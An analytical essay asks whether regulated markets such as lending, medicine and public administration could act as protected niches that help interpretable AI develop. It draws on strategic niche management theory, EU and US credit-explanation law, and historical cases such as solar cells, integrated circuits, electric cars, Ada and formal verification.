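# Credit, medicine and public administration as protected markets for interpretable AI

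## What a protected niche is, and the claim about interpretable AI

Strategic niche management is an approach in innovation studies that researchers developed in the 1990s, largely with cleaner transport in mind. Its proponents argue that a new technology too costly or too crude for the open market can improve inside a niche, a space protected from ordinary competition, and later challenge the dominant technology in the open market. Interpretable AI, meaning AI whose route from input to output people can inspect, may be in a similar position. The models that dominate the general market are opaque even to the companies that build them. But lenders, hospitals and public agencies often owe people reasons for their decisions, and that duty could protect interpretable models while they improve.

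A loan refusal in Germany shows how the duty arises. A bank turned down an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, because of her credit score from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency. According to the law firm TLT's note *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, she asked SCHUFA to erase its entry on her and to show her the data. SCHUFA told her the score, outlined how it calculates scores, and withheld the rest as a trade secret. The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

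A later Austrian case settled what a person in her position may ask for. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated rating by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer had a right to an explanation good enough for him to understand the decision and challenge it. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, the scoring firm has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but does not have to disclose its algorithm.

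Suppose OQ's bank takes the duty seriously and buys a scoring model whose reasons it can read directly. The firm that sells the model uses the money to get better at building such models, tries larger ones, and eventually shows the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) how to build theirs so that people can see why they answer as they do. This could happen, but how likely it is depends on markets and institutions as much as on computer science. Strategic niche management is the body of theory closest to this problem.

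### Shelter and its planned removal

*Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (Kemp, Schot and Hoogma, 1998) gave strategic niche management its standard definition. The term means setting up, developing and then deliberately winding down protected spaces in which people try out a promising technology in real use. The trials are meant to find out whether the technology is desirable and to speed up its development and spread. *Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition* (Schot, Kemp and colleagues, 1999), which summarises a European transport project, repeats the definition almost word for word, including the phrase "controlled phase-out".

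In this theory, a niche is temporary. Its manager gradually exposes the technology to competition, and the technology has succeeded only if it survives. People who borrow the idea often leave out this phase-out, which matters a good deal for interpretable AI. Nobody plans to phase out the duty to explain a loan refusal, because it exists for the applicant's sake. A firm that sells explainable scoring to banks can therefore rely on that duty indefinitely and never have to sell to customers who don't care about explanations.

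New technologies need shelter because the established technology has advantages beyond its own merits. Transition scholars use the term "regime" for the dominant technology together with the skills, rules, firms, infrastructure and habits that keep it in place. Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*, list the forces that keep a regime stable. Economic forces include money already invested in plants and the low costs that come with scale. Social and cognitive forces include routines that keep people from noticing developments outside their focus. Political forces include lobbying and regulations that favour incumbents.

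In AI the regime is the large opaque model trained for general performance, together with the data centres, engineering skills and performance tests built around it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes the economics as a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, capability raises expectations of productivity, and those expectations attract more finance. Interpretability has no place of its own in that loop. A laboratory that uses computing power to make a model interpretable has less left to make it capable, unless the same work does both.

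Niches and regimes sit within a wider "landscape" of slow trends and sudden shocks, such as urbanisation, recessions and wars, that are beyond the control of either. Scholars call this scheme of niche, regime and landscape the multi-level perspective. Geels and Schot (2007) liken niches to "incubation rooms" in which small networks of dedicated people, often outsiders, develop an invention that still performs poorly.

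In *Experimenting for Sustainable Transport*, Hoogma, Kemp and colleagues (2002) propose that even a good niche cannot overturn a regime unless three developments coincide: the niche technology grows and gains from its own growth, engineers run out of ways to make progress within the regime, and outside events create problems that the regime handles badly. If they are right, interpretable AI is unlikely to displace opaque models for now, because opaque models are still improving fast. A serious accident that investigators traced to a model nobody understood might count as one of these outside events.

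### What goes on inside a niche

Schot and Geels's *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys* reviews a decade of research on why some niches grow. Researchers in the field study three internal processes, including the forming of expectations and the building of social networks. Expectations attract attention and justify continued protection, and they help more when they are widely shared, specific, and supported by results from current projects. A useful network is broad, with several kinds of participants and some outsiders, and deep, with members who can commit their own organisations' resources.

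The remaining process is learning, which covers user preferences, maintenance, production, regulation, cultural meaning and effects on society as well as engineering. First-order learning means collecting facts and improving the design within existing assumptions, while second-order learning means changing those assumptions. A lender that works out how to word its reasons so that customers stop telephoning has done first-order learning. It would be second-order learning if AI developers came to regard opacity as a defect in any model, whatever its test scores. Hoogma and colleagues hold that a regime shift requires second-order learning.

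Many of the demonstration projects that Schot and Geels review had narrow networks and produced mostly first-order learning. Participants tended not to question a project's premises when no outsiders were involved, and projects that lacked members of the existing regime ran short of resources and institutional support. Consumer lending involves banks, scoring firms and financial regulators, but these all belong to the regime of finance. The laboratories that train frontier models have little part in designing credit scores, so there is no obvious way for a scoring firm's lessons to reach them.

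Hoogma and colleagues also distinguish two stages of protection. A technological niche consists of experiments and pilot projects, where the technology's advantages are still only promised. In a market niche, ordinary buyers and sellers trade the technology because both see a specific advantage in it, though it may still receive some special treatment. Explainable credit scoring is a market niche by this definition. A technology in a market niche may branch into new applications, stay where it is or die out.

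Schot and colleagues describe two larger outcomes for a technology, which can become a component of the existing regime or an element of a new one. They loosely connect these outcomes to how the experimenters worked. A technology will most probably stay in its niche if the experimenters took both the users and the surrounding technical system as given. It has the best chance of contributing to a new regime if they left both open. For interpretable AI, the smaller success would be that frontier companies adopt inspection tools but keep training opaque models, and the larger would be that they build models differently.

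In 2012 Adrian Smith and Rob Raven, two transition scholars, recast this as three functions that a niche serves for a technology. Shielding protects it from market selection. Nurturing supports learning, networks and expectations. Empowering prepares it for life outside the niche, through one of two strategies. A fit-and-conform strategy makes the technology competitive by the regime's existing standards. For example, an interpretable model matches opaque ones on accuracy and cost, so buyers choose it even when they have no interest in explanations. In a stretch-and-transform strategy, advocates get the standards changed. They might persuade governments or large customers to require an inspectable mechanism in every powerful model sold. This takes far more political effort than the first strategy because it means changing rules that suit the incumbents.

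The theory fits lending imperfectly, for two reasons. First, it was meant for radical inventions that existing users and infrastructure were not ready for, whereas points-based credit scorecards are decades old. Lending is to some extent a refuge where an older, simpler kind of model has survived, and a refuge need not generate improvements as an incubator does. Second, regulation created the protected niche in lending. Ashford and Hall (2018) object that early proponents of niche management turned away from using regulation to force disruptive change, although some had earlier acknowledged that it can redirect a technology dramatically. If Ashford and Hall are right, a regulator who wanted interpretable frontier models might do better to require them outright than to wait for lessons from the credit market.

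### Three things that go by the name of interpretability

"Interpretable AI" covers three different technologies, and a niche could nurture one of them while doing nothing for the others.

A model is interpretable by design when its own structure shows how the inputs produce the output. The generalized additive model (GAM) is a standard example. It computes a score as a sum of one curve per input:

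score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(length of credit history)

Here b is a starting value, and each f is a curve the model has learned from past loans. Some versions add a few terms that combine two inputs. Suppose an applicant's debt takes 40 points off the score, a short credit history takes off 25, and income adds 20. The lender can name debt and short history as the reasons for refusal, and those reasons come directly from the sum that produced it.

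In post-hoc explanation, an opaque model produces a score, and a second method, called feature attribution, then estimates how sensitive that score was to each input. The lender might send a letter giving the same two reasons, but whether they are true now depends on how well the second method describes the first model. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026), Julius Adebayo reports a test of this. He took an image-recognition model, replaced its last layer with random values, and applied fifteen attribution methods to the damaged model. The methods still produced pictures that look to a person like sensible explanations. Adebayo runs Guide Labs, a company that sells an alternative, so he has an interest in the result. He grants that attribution can give real insight to someone who uses it carefully and knows how the model was trained. Still, applicants have little reason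 to trust a method whose output looks equally convincing for a working model and a broken one.

Mechanistic interpretability is research into the computations inside a trained neural network. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can observe that an internal feature that represents Dallas activates one that represents Texas, and that "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin". Anthropic's researchers trace such chains, which they call circuits.

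The work is far from complete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers had by then traced only a few circuits, by hand, and he expects there to be millions.

Adebayo also doubts the foundations of this research. Sparse autoencoders, the tool that researchers use to separate a network's activity into readable features, yield different features when trained from different random starting points. He also cites experiments in which randomised versions scored as well as trained ones on several standard measures. He classes this research with post-hoc explanation, since both begin after training. But the distinction is worth keeping, because an attribution method relates the output to the inputs, whereas a circuit is a hypothesis about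 the steps in between, which researchers can test by altering those steps.

For a bank with a few dozen columns of data on each applicant, a GAM or an attribution method will often be enough to write the letter explaining its decision. Neither helps much in understanding how a language model with billions of parameters produces a sentence. This gap is the main reason to examine each part of the hopeful claim about interpretable AI before accepting it.

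### Five links

Nobody appears to have published work that explicitly applies strategic niche management to interpretable AI. Herrera comes closest by treating AI as a regime in the transition scholars' sense, but his four elements are finance, infrastructure, capability and productivity, and they don't include a protected alternative to the dominant kind of model. The argument has to be pieced together from transition studies, credit and data protection law, machine learning research, and statements by companies with a commercial interest. In the strongest form that seems fair, it has five links.

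1. Rules in lending, medicine and government create demand for interpretability itself, and not merely for a document with reasons in it.
2. That demand brings in enough money to matter beside what companies spend on opaque models.
3. The money buys learning, so that interpretable systems become better or cheaper.
4. What people learn applies to general-purpose models.
5. The resulting technology holds its own where no rule protects it.

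The claim fails if any of these five links fails. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the claim would have about a one-in-three chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent is made up, and the real chances surely differ from link to link. The arithmetic only shows how a claim can be plausible at every step and still improbable as a whole.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling somewhat weakens the link between rules and demand for interpretable AI. If a firm may keep its algorithm secret and has to explain only the principles it applied, it might satisfy the court with a well-written account of an opaque model. Whether it can do so honestly is a technical question. Unless supervisors check that the stated reasons are the true ones, a buyer who wants to comply at the lowest cost has little reason to prefer a GAM.

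A bank's heavy spending on explanation may also produce little learning if the money goes to lawyers, documentation and software licences. Learning by doing, the improvement that comes from making and using a product, requires suppliers to build system after system and carry lessons from one to the next. Even then, they may become very good at something narrow. A decade of fitting smooth curves to repayment records would teach them something real, but the developer of a language model might have no use for it.

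The links also conflict with one another. Strict and permanent rules would strengthen demand, but they would also shield the technology from the exposure that prepares it for open competition. A supplier that fits its product more closely to one sector's paperwork can charge more there, but it learns less that anyone else could use.

### Who expects it to happen

Amodei states the commercial hope most clearly. He writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a business advantage, especially in industries where the ability to explain decisions is "at a premium". He names mortgage assessment as a use where opacity is a legal barrier to adoption, and he tells competitors who dislike the prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves. Jonathan Dahlberg, who leads applied AI work at Anthropic, takes a similar view in Deloitte's consultancy paper *AI interpretability challenge*,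 where he expects interpretability research to become essential in regulated industries.

This route differs from the one in which a credit-scoring firm grows and teaches the frontier laboratories. Anthropic does its research on its own large models and would sell the results to lenders. If that works, nobody has to transfer lessons from small models to large ones, and the protected sectors would contribute revenue. Success would then depend mostly on the first two links, and on whether circuits can provide a lawful explanation for a mortgage applicant.

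So far the revenue has not driven the research. In a 2025 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei cited Anthropic's early investment in mechanistic interpretability as proof of its commitment to safety, because the work did not make money. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the work had no commercial value for its first four years and that such value was just coming into view, "a little bit in the distance". Anthropic, whose founders believed in the work, protected it from market pressure in those years by funding it from the company's research budget. Schot and Geels count such research programmes among the places where new technologies escape market selection. The field's early progress is therefore not evidence that regulated customers pay for learning.

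Adebayo argues that developers should build human-readable concepts into a model from the beginning, as Guide Labs has done with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Companies and professionals already use AI to screen job candidates, assist clinicians and search legal documents, and people expect strict standards of reliability and accountability in such work. He thinks reverse engineering will never meet those standards, because nothing in ordinary training makes a model organise its knowledge in a form that an outside tool can read. In niche terms, building in the concepts is a fit-and-conform strategy, since Adebayo insists that such models need not give up capability. He does not estimate what clinicians or employers would pay for interpretability.

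Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, values interpretability as one tool among many but calls it "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. This view also matters for the market, because hospitals and agencies that adopt it could feel justified in buying an opaque model and spending on testing, monitoring and human review.

In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), from the research lab of the French data protection authority, raise a more radical doubt. They ask why explainable AI has never become a stable scientific field with agreed methods, and answer that technical failure is only part of the reason. They argue that the field sits between AI and its critics, and that one of its functions is to absorb the critics' objections so that people accept AI more readily. This sociological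 argument does not show that any particular method explains nothing. But if it is right about why explanations are in demand, a growing market for them could help opaque models enter lending and medicine by giving regulators and the public the reassurance they ask for.

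## What earlier protected technologies show about how learning spreads

The claim about interpretable AI depends partly on whether protected sales make a product better or cheaper, and whether the improvement then reaches buyers outside the protected market. Both are old questions in the history of technology. Solar panels and microchips began with customers who would pay almost any price, and later sold widely. The electric cars of the 1990s and the programming language Ada also had protected markets, but spread little beyond them.

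### The learning curve and its weak points

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published his observation that the cost of building an aeroplane falls in a regular way as the number built goes up. Economists call this Wright's law, the experience curve or the learning curve, and usually write it as

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first one, C(x) is the cost of the latest one, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each time x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the share of the cost saved at each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b). This is the standard definition, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) also uses.

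Suppose a firm builds explainable scoring systems for banks. The first costs $1 million and the firm's learning rate is 20 per cent, which makes b about 0.32. The second system then costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. If fifty banks want one, the last costs about $284,000 to build. The firm would have to build about 430 systems to halve that figure, which it will never do with only fifty customers.

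The early doublings of cumulative output take very little production, so even a small niche can move a new product a long way down its learning curve. Lenders, by contrast, have been building credit scorecards for decades, so the next doubling would take as many scorecards as they have ever built.

The curve shows that costs fall as cumulative output rises, but using it to justify subsidies requires evidence that the added output causes the fall. For most products, output grows at a fairly steady percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that cumulative output then grows just as steadily, so a forecast based on experience looks almost the same as one based on time. If costs fall over time regardless of how much anyone buys, a government does better to wait than to pay for early units. Falling costs may also cause output to rise, because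 a product that gets cheaper for some other reason will sell more.

The Second World War offers a way around both problems, because armies ordered what the fighting required and production rose and then collapsed. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity in American war production, along with cost data on more than 500 military products. Production of one Ford armoured car peaked at about 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the hours of labour in each car kept falling. Across all their data, they attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time, with large differences between products. Protected demand therefore does produce learning, but crediting sales with the whole learning rate read off a price chart may overstate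 their effect by a factor of two.

Even the half associated with experience may not come from production itself. Lafond and colleagues point out that their measure picks up anything that grows with output, including research spending. At an event recorded by the US National Academies, one speaker noted that the cost of solar power in Japan barely moved during the years of basic research and fell quickly only after large sums went into applied research. This matters for interpretable AI because, if research produces most of the gains, a protected market is a roundabout way to fund work that a government can pay for directly.

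The curve also depends on making the same unit repeatedly. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which estimates what fusion power stations might cost, applies the curve to parts that factories could make repeatedly, such as magnet modules and standardised buildings. Costs sometimes rise with experience. The speaker at the National Academies event gave the Lockheed TriStar airliner and the nuclear reactors of the United States and France as examples.

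Software fits the formula badly. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so making ten thousand copies of a scoring model doesn't show that anyone has learned anything. A better unit to count might be one new model, fitted to a lender's data, tested and approved. But every lender has different data and customers, so such a model is more like a reactor than a solar panel. I ignored this difficulty in my worked example above.

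### Solar cells

Solar cells had a series of protected markets. The American satellite Vanguard 1 carried them into orbit in 1958. Their price hardly mattered for long missions because there was little else to use. In the 1970s, customers far from any power line began to buy them, such as the operators of navigation buoys, offshore platforms and telephone relay stations. These buyers compared the cost of a panel with the cost of sending someone to change a battery. Japan began to subsidise panels on house roofs in 1994, and Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a price fixed for twenty years. Each group of buyers was larger than the last and needed a lower price, or a subsidy to make up the difference.

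By the end of 2025 a solar module cost about nine cents per watt, according to the industry's technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026). The roadmap puts the learning rate, the fall in price with each doubling of cumulative shipments, at 26 per cent for 1976 to 2025. Manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts of modules by then, but only 3.1 gigawatts, a tenth of one per cent, by the end of 2003. Growth from the first megawatt to 3.1 gigawatts took more than eleven doublings, and growth from there to 3,178 gigawatts took ten. Niche markets such as satellites, buoys and subsidised roofs therefore carried solar power through about half of its doublings with a thousandth of the output. This is the solar record's best argument for niches, and it means that a small market for interpretable AI is not in itself a reason to dismiss the idea.

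The learning rate is less certain than the 26 per cent figure suggests. *Scaling Solar* (Kim et al., 2025) gives about 20 per cent per doubling, while TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* reports that the roadmap's own data yield 40.8 per cent when the calculation starts in 2006. After ten doublings, the price falls to 11 per cent of its starting level at a 20 per cent learning rate, 5 per cent at a 26 per cent rate, and 0.5 per cent at a 40.8 per cent rate. The choice of period can therefore change a long forecast twentyfold.

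These figures are also prices, which depend on manufacturers' margins as much as on their skill. Module prices plunged in 2024, partly because factories could make far more than they could sell, and rose by about 9 per cent in 2025 after China regulated the market, although manufacturers had lost none of their skill. The underlying downward trend is still hard to doubt. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) records that investment in solar power fell by 11.5 per cent in 2025 while newly installed capacity grew by more than 15 per cent.

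Kim et al. attribute the early price falls to more efficient modules, and find that economies of scale became important after 2001. Sales in these niches therefore seem to have paid for better engineering first and for large factories later. Both benefits passed easily from one market to the next because the product hardly changed once solar cells were used on the ground as well as in space, and a module that could power a relay station could also power a house.

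### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines several transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first in 1958. He had no government money, but he knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. Private customers were sceptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers, according to *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation history of the industry (Slomovic, 1988). Two government decisions put integrated circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA chose them for the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile.

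The average price of an integrated circuit then fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, according to the economist John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) draws on Tilton to put the learning rate of early semiconductors at between 20 and 30 per cent. Governments bought every integrated circuit shipped in 1962 and one in ten by 1978.

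The government's share fell because other customers arrived. Slomovic's figures for semiconductors of all kinds show federal purchases rising from $258 million in 1960, or 48 per cent of the market, to $536 million in 1977, or 12 per cent. Everyone else's purchases grew fourteenfold over the same period. When other customers' purchases grow this much faster, a protected niche becomes unimportant without anyone having to close it.

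Mowery compares the prospect of military orders to a prize. Texas Instruments spent its own money on a product that met military requirements because success would bring a large contract. New firms benefited especially. In 1959 they received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts in semiconductors but made 63 per cent of the industry's sales. A buyer who cares more about the result than about who delivers it gives outsiders a chance that a research agency might not.

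The government was also paying for research, so some of the fall in chip prices that people credit to Minuteman and Apollo came from that research rather than from learning by doing. Tilton put the government's share of the industry's research spending at nearly 25 per cent in the late 1950s. A National Academies history gives an estimate of 40 to 45 per cent, which includes indirect funding and runs to the early 1970s.

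Knowledge also moved unusually freely between firms, so a firm that won a missile contract could start from what the whole industry knew. AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor, was facing an antitrust suit and had reason not to look like a monopolist. In 1951 it held a symposium on the transistor for 139 people from industry, 121 from the armed forces and 41 university scientists, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. When the suit ended in 1956, AT&T agreed to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates.

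In the 1960s, the military and computer makers both wanted chips that packed many components into a small, reliable package. Their needs later diverged. According to Slomovic, the armed forces needed chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, with strict reliability paperwork and a guaranteed supply for the whole life of a weapon. Commercial firms lost interest in such orders. By 1979 the Pentagon was struggling so much to keep up that it launched its own chip programme, whose cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. If the military's demands had been that specialised in 1962, its money might have produced excellent missile chips without giving rise to a computer industry. A supplier that tailors interpretable AI to banks likewise risks building something of little use elsewhere.

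### Electric cars and shared bicycles

Hoogma and colleagues studied eight transport experiments from the 1990s, four with electric vehicles and four with new ways of sharing or organising transport. They had helped to create strategic niche management, so their disappointment with the results carries some weight.

In the French town of La Rochelle, households and businesses leased fifty electric Peugeots and Citroëns at a subsidised rate between late 1993 and late 1995. The drivers liked the cars, and half of them decided to buy the one they had tested. PSA, the manufacturer, projected sales of 2,000 a year, rising to 10,000 by 2000, but sold little more than a thousand a year. It had assumed that the general public would like the cars as much as the test drivers did, but the public had not spent months learning to fit an electric car into daily life.

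A Norwegian company, PIVCO, designed an electric two-seater from scratch. National pride and a range of public support measures helped it catch on in Norway, but Californians found it too slow for their highways. Hoogma and colleagues conclude that niches "can become like prisons", since the company had adapted its car to conditions that existed nowhere else. PIVCO was losing money when Ford bought it. On the German island of Rügen, carmakers and their suppliers tested sixty converted electric cars over four years. The trial confirmed their low opinion of battery power, and they cited it to justify working on fuel cells instead.

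The clearest success was car-sharing in Switzerland, where members started the scheme themselves, lent it money at low interest and cleaned the cars. The Swiss co-operatives took seven years to reach 5,000 members, but the largest organisation eventually had 35,000.

Looking back over the whole set of experiments, Hoogma and colleagues write that they had been "over-optimistic" about niche management as a tool for transition. The feedback by which a technology grows out of its niche was much weaker and slower than they had expected, taking five years or more. Production runs were too short to lower costs by much. The experiments remained isolated events and did not lead companies to change strategy or make further major investments.

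Electric cars did reach a mass market some two decades later, and in Norway, which had kept its incentives, people now buy hardly any other kind of new car. Most of the improvement in the batteries had come from consumer electronics, where lithium-ion cells first became cheap and reliable in camcorders, laptops and telephones. Norway's incentives did little for the electric cars of the 1990s, but they were in place when good batteries became available.

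### Ada and mathematical proof

Safety-critical software had a wealthier backer than any of these vehicles, the US Department of Defense. In the 1970s the department was maintaining programs in hundreds of programming languages, and it paid for the design of a single new one, Ada, whose compilers detect many kinds of mistake before a program runs. The department made Ada its standard language in the 1980s, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 1990. The mandate ended in 1997. By then commercial programmers had settled on C and C++, which had cheaper tools and many more trained people, and the military had become a minor customer for software.

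Ada still runs in aircraft, railway signalling and air traffic control, but the mandate never made it a general-purpose standard. Chips had the same patron but were easier to adopt, because a computer maker could buy a chip developed for a missile and solder it in. A company that wanted Ada had to retrain its programmers and rewrite or connect its existing code. The benefit was fewer faults, which most software buyers in those years did not pay extra for.

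Formal verification goes further than Ada by using computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Engineers used it for the safety-critical software of the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Airbus has used related methods on flight-control software, and since 2011 aviation certification guidance has set out how manufacturers can use proofs in place of some tests. Rail and aviation regulators created a market for proof, but for decades the method spread slowly beyond such fields, partly because it took so much labour. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, after about twenty person-years of work. Each new program needs a new proof, so there is little of the repeated output that drives a learning curve.

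Chip design was an exception. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made mistakes in division, and replacing the faulty chips cost the company $475 million. Chip makers then invested heavily in formal verification. They valued proofs more after seeing what a fault could cost, and they could spread the cost of each proof over millions of identical chips.

The cost of proof has recently begun to fall for a different reason, which is that AI models can write the proofs. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step mechanically, so the model that writes the proof can be opaque. Somebody still has to state correctly what the program should do, and for ordinary business software that can be the hardest part. But labour was the main obstacle, and general-purpose AI reduced it after forty years of sales to railways and aircraft makers had failed to. The specialists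 and a number of mathematicians had built the proof languages, the checkers and the libraries of worked proofs from which the models learned. A niche can therefore be useful without growing, if it keeps a technique and its tools in use until something else makes them affordable.

### Four ways a niche can end

In the early theory of niches, success meant substitution, in which the new technology replaces the old. Integrated circuits, for example, replaced circuits wired together from separate transistors. Schot and Geels review later research that found other outcomes were also common.

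One is incorporation, where the established industry adopts the new technology to solve a problem of its own. Rob Raven, who studied the burning of biomass, found that electricity companies adopted it by mixing biomass with coal in existing power stations. Tighter regulation and further experience then led to larger changes. Incorporation can also subject a technology to two sets of rules. When power companies began to burn waste, they faced emission limits that were stricter for waste than for electricity, and disputes over whether organic waste counted as biomass and so qualified for subsidies.

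Adrian Smith found another outcome, translation, in British organic food and green housing. Activists and architects developed new practices in these niches largely on their own, and mainstream firms then took only the parts that they could adapt to their business. For example, a large housebuilder might copy an ecological settlement's insulation but not its communal way of life. The pioneers may see this as a defeat, but it probably spreads their methods to more houses than they could reach themselves.

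The remaining outcome is isolation. Many of the transport experiments ended this way, including some that had worked. The University of Portsmouth ran a pool of shared bicycles that users unlocked with smartcards. It had no theft or vandalism, which had ruined earlier schemes. The supplier of the bicycle racks took over the marketing rights but found only one other customer, in Rotterdam.

For interpretable AI, incorporation would mean adding inspection tools to opaque models, and substitution would mean building models in a different way. In translation, frontier developers might borrow only a practice, such as the way a bank documents and challenges its models. A credit-scoring model cannot grow into a language model, so a scoring firm can influence frontier AI only through incorporation or translation, and both depend on people at the frontier companies wanting the firm's tools or practices.

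### What separates the cases

Five conditions seem to distinguish the technologies that spread beyond their protected markets from those that didn't: the next market buys the same product; cost falls with volume; the technology has a series of niches to move through, each within reach of the one before; people share what they learn across projects; and outside pressure makes the established industry receptive.

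| Technology | Same product in the next market | Cost fell with volume | Ladder of niches | Lessons pooled | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Yes | Yes | Satellites, remote sites, roofs, power stations | Partly | Oil crises, climate policy |
| Integrated circuits | Yes, in the 1960s | Yes | Missiles, computers, consumer goods | Yes | Little |
| Electric cars of the 1990s | Only where driving conditions matched | Hardly, too few made | Broken | Hardly | Weak |
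| Ada | Yes, but with high switching costs | Little | Short: aircraft, rail | Yes, an open standard | None that favoured it |
| Formal verification | No, each program needs a new proof | Little | Rail, aircraft, chip design | Partly, through shared tools | The Pentium fault, for chip makers |

The first two columns matter most. Solar modules and integrated circuits had both advantages, and none of the other three clearly had either. A study of memory chips by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, which Lafond and colleagues cite, suggests that the spread of learning depends heavily on the product staying the same. They found that learning passed strongly between firms, even across national borders, but passed from one generation of chip to the next in only two of the seven cases they examined. If experience with one memory chip often fails to help with its direct successor, accumulating experience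 with credit scores is unlikely, by itself, to help much with language models.

Pooling lessons seems necessary but not sufficient, since Ada was an open standard that anyone could study. Frank Geels and Rob Raven describe how pooling works. Each local project produces lessons tied to its own place and partners. If somebody compares the projects and extracts what they have in common, the niche as a whole builds up shared knowledge, and the next project can start from there. Even a failed project adds to it. The comparison usually falls to trade associations, professional societies, or a firm involved across the projects, as Shell was in Dutch solar projects of the late 1990s. A self-service electric car scheme outside Paris had nobody in that role. According to Hoogma and colleagues, it produced many useful lessons but no mechanism for passing them on.

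Schot and Geels observe that competition works against pooling knowledge because rivals keep what they learn to themselves. The difficulty is obvious in lending, where SCHUFA treated even the workings of an existing score as a trade secret. AT&T shared its knowledge of transistors while it faced an antitrust suit, but scoring firms are under no comparable pressure to share what they learn with one another.

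The evidence on outside pressure is mixed. Integrated circuits needed little of it, because they soon beat the alternative on cost and reliability. Outside pressure mattered more for benefits that buyers did not ordinarily pay for, such as clean electricity or arithmetic that is correct in every case. Most users of AI do not ordinarily pay for interpretability either, so it may need a shock or a law more than chips did.

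Hoogma and colleagues add a condition that is not in the table, that the new technology must improve faster than the one it competes with. The electric cars of the 1990s did not meet this condition, because petrol cars were improving too. Interpretable AI faces the same problem because opaque models are also improving.

None of this is a tested theory. Hoogma and colleagues chose their eight experiments to illustrate niche management, and say that the sample is biased and unrepresentative. Schot and Geels acknowledge that researchers had used the approach mainly to explain projects after they ended, and had not yet used it to guide one from the start. Solar power and microchips are discussed here because they succeeded, and few people write histories of protected technologies that disappeared. With five conditions and five cases, a pattern is also easy to find, and other cases might well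 produce a different list.

Whether a technology seems to have spread also depends on when one looks. A reader in 2002 would have concluded that electric cars had stayed isolated, and a reader in 2015 might have said the same of software proofs. A better test would take every technology that governments or large customers were sheltering in, say, 1975, and count how many had spread after ten, twenty and forty years. Without such a count, we have no base rate for judging whether what lenders pay for will spread to the rest of AI, and the famous successes almost certainly make the odds look better than they are.

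## Lending: what the rules require lenders to explain

Interpretable models can spread from lending to the rest of AI only if lenders want them, and the law gives lenders less reason to want them than the hopeful claim assumes. Neither US federal law nor EU law requires lenders to use interpretable models. Lenders must give applicants reasons for particular decisions, and banks are supposed to check that their models work. These duties protect interpretable models only where lenders would struggle to meet them with opaque ones, so much depends on how accurate the reasons must be and whether anyone checks.

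### Specific reasons under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to give refused applicants the reasons. This duty makes discrimination harder to hide and lets applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances next time. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must send its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, its adverse action notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

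*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would find it baffling; the bureau's example is "age of automobile". But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there too briefly. The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

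Lenders must therefore be truthful about which inputs mattered. A bank could comply using a model that its own staff don't fully understand, provided it had a reliable way to find the main factors behind each refusal.

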